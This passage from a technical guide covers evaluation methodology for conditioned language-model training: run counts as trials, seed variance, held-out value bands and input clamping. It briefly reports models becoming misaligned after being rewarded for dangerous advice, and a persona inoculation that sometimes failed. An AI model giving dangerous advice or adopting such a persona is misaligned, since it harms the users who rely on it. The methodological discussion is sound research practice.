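Testing one model provides evidence about that model. For a claim that a training method produces a safe default, each training run counts as one trial, even if the resulting model is tested on a thousand answers. If ten runs all pass, the method could still have a failure rate of 26%, and if only three runs are tested and all pass, it could be 63%. Inoculation against the Hitler persona failed in one run out of ten. If the true failure rate is 10%, a test of three runs would find no failures 73% of the time.

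The random seed can matter as much as the method under test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, with average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread exceeded the effect of every change to the data or method the study tried. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, in this case a standard deviation of 4.4 points with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Other traits can be stable across seeds, and all three models always reasoned in Greek. Safety can also vary with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that one recipe gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

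It is better to report every run separately, because an average over seeds may not describe any of them. When O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models for dangerous advice over 2,000 training steps, some runs became misaligned several hundred steps before others, and some never did. Average misalignment rises gradually across such runs even if it doesn't in any single run.

### Hiding part of the range

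Extrapolation is hard to score when no example of the right answer exists. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick solved this by leaving part of the range out of training and testing the model on that part. The developer of the formality model could train a second model only on scores from 2 to 5, then generate text with the score set to 6. The developer could compare the output with real texts that score 6, and people can check that the classifier still works on those texts.

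If a model fails on the hidden band, that is a strong reason not to trust the same method beyond the data. Success is weaker evidence, because a model that continues the trend past 6 and one that levels off at 6 would both pass but differ at 7. Formality may also work differently above 6, for example by requiring legal vocabulary that the corpus lacks. If the developer started from a model with ordinary pretraining, that model was probably already trained on very formal text, so only the hidden band's label is new.

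The developer can learn more by hiding bands of different widths. Testing models trained up to 3, 4 and 5 at 6 shows how quickly the error grows with distance from the trained range. In Padmakumar and colleagues' protein experiments, successes became several times rarer with each further point. If the pattern here is similar, the developer could probably make a rough forecast for 7 but only a poor one for 10.

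### Rejecting, clamping and setting a default

Tests will turn up inputs that a model handles badly, and the cheapest remedy is often to stop them from reaching the network.

Rejecting means returning an error, as OpenAI's interface does when a request sets GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort to "none". The user learns of the problem at once but gets no answer. A program that receives the error may repeat the request without the setting, so the default needs testing as well.

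Clamping replaces an out-of-range number with the nearest trained one, such as 9 with 6. The service keeps running, and the output comes from a condition that the evaluator has tested. This suits users who want as much formality as they can get, but it misleads anyone who needs exactly 9 unless the software reports the change. Clamping also works only for ordered values. A misspelt word has no nearest value, and software that looked for a familiar tag inside the user's text would turn "not good" into "good". In a sweep through a clamped interface, the results go flat beyond the edge of the range regardless of how the network would extrapolate, so an evaluator has to switch the clamp off to test the network itself.

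An explicit default fills in a value when the user gives none. For example, OpenAI's interface runs several GPT-6 models at medium effort if the user doesn't set an effort level. Of the three safeguards, only this one makes a missing tag harmless without refusing the request. If the software put the good tag in front of every untagged prompt to Korbak and colleagues' model, the measured toxicity of 0.0011 would also apply to users who omit the tag. The default would not protect against hostile text after the tag.

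Developers can reject unknown words, clamp out-of-range numbers with a notice, and fill in missing values. They can also check the output. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) describes a system that measures each text with ordinary code, accepts it if the value falls in the requested interval, and otherwise sends it back for editing. Between 92.5% and 98.8% of texts met the target after fewer than two rounds of edits on average, compared with 21.1% to 31.6% with the prompt alone. Requiring four readability formulas to agree often made the target impossible, so the system uses their average. Control was still weaker at both ends of the scale.
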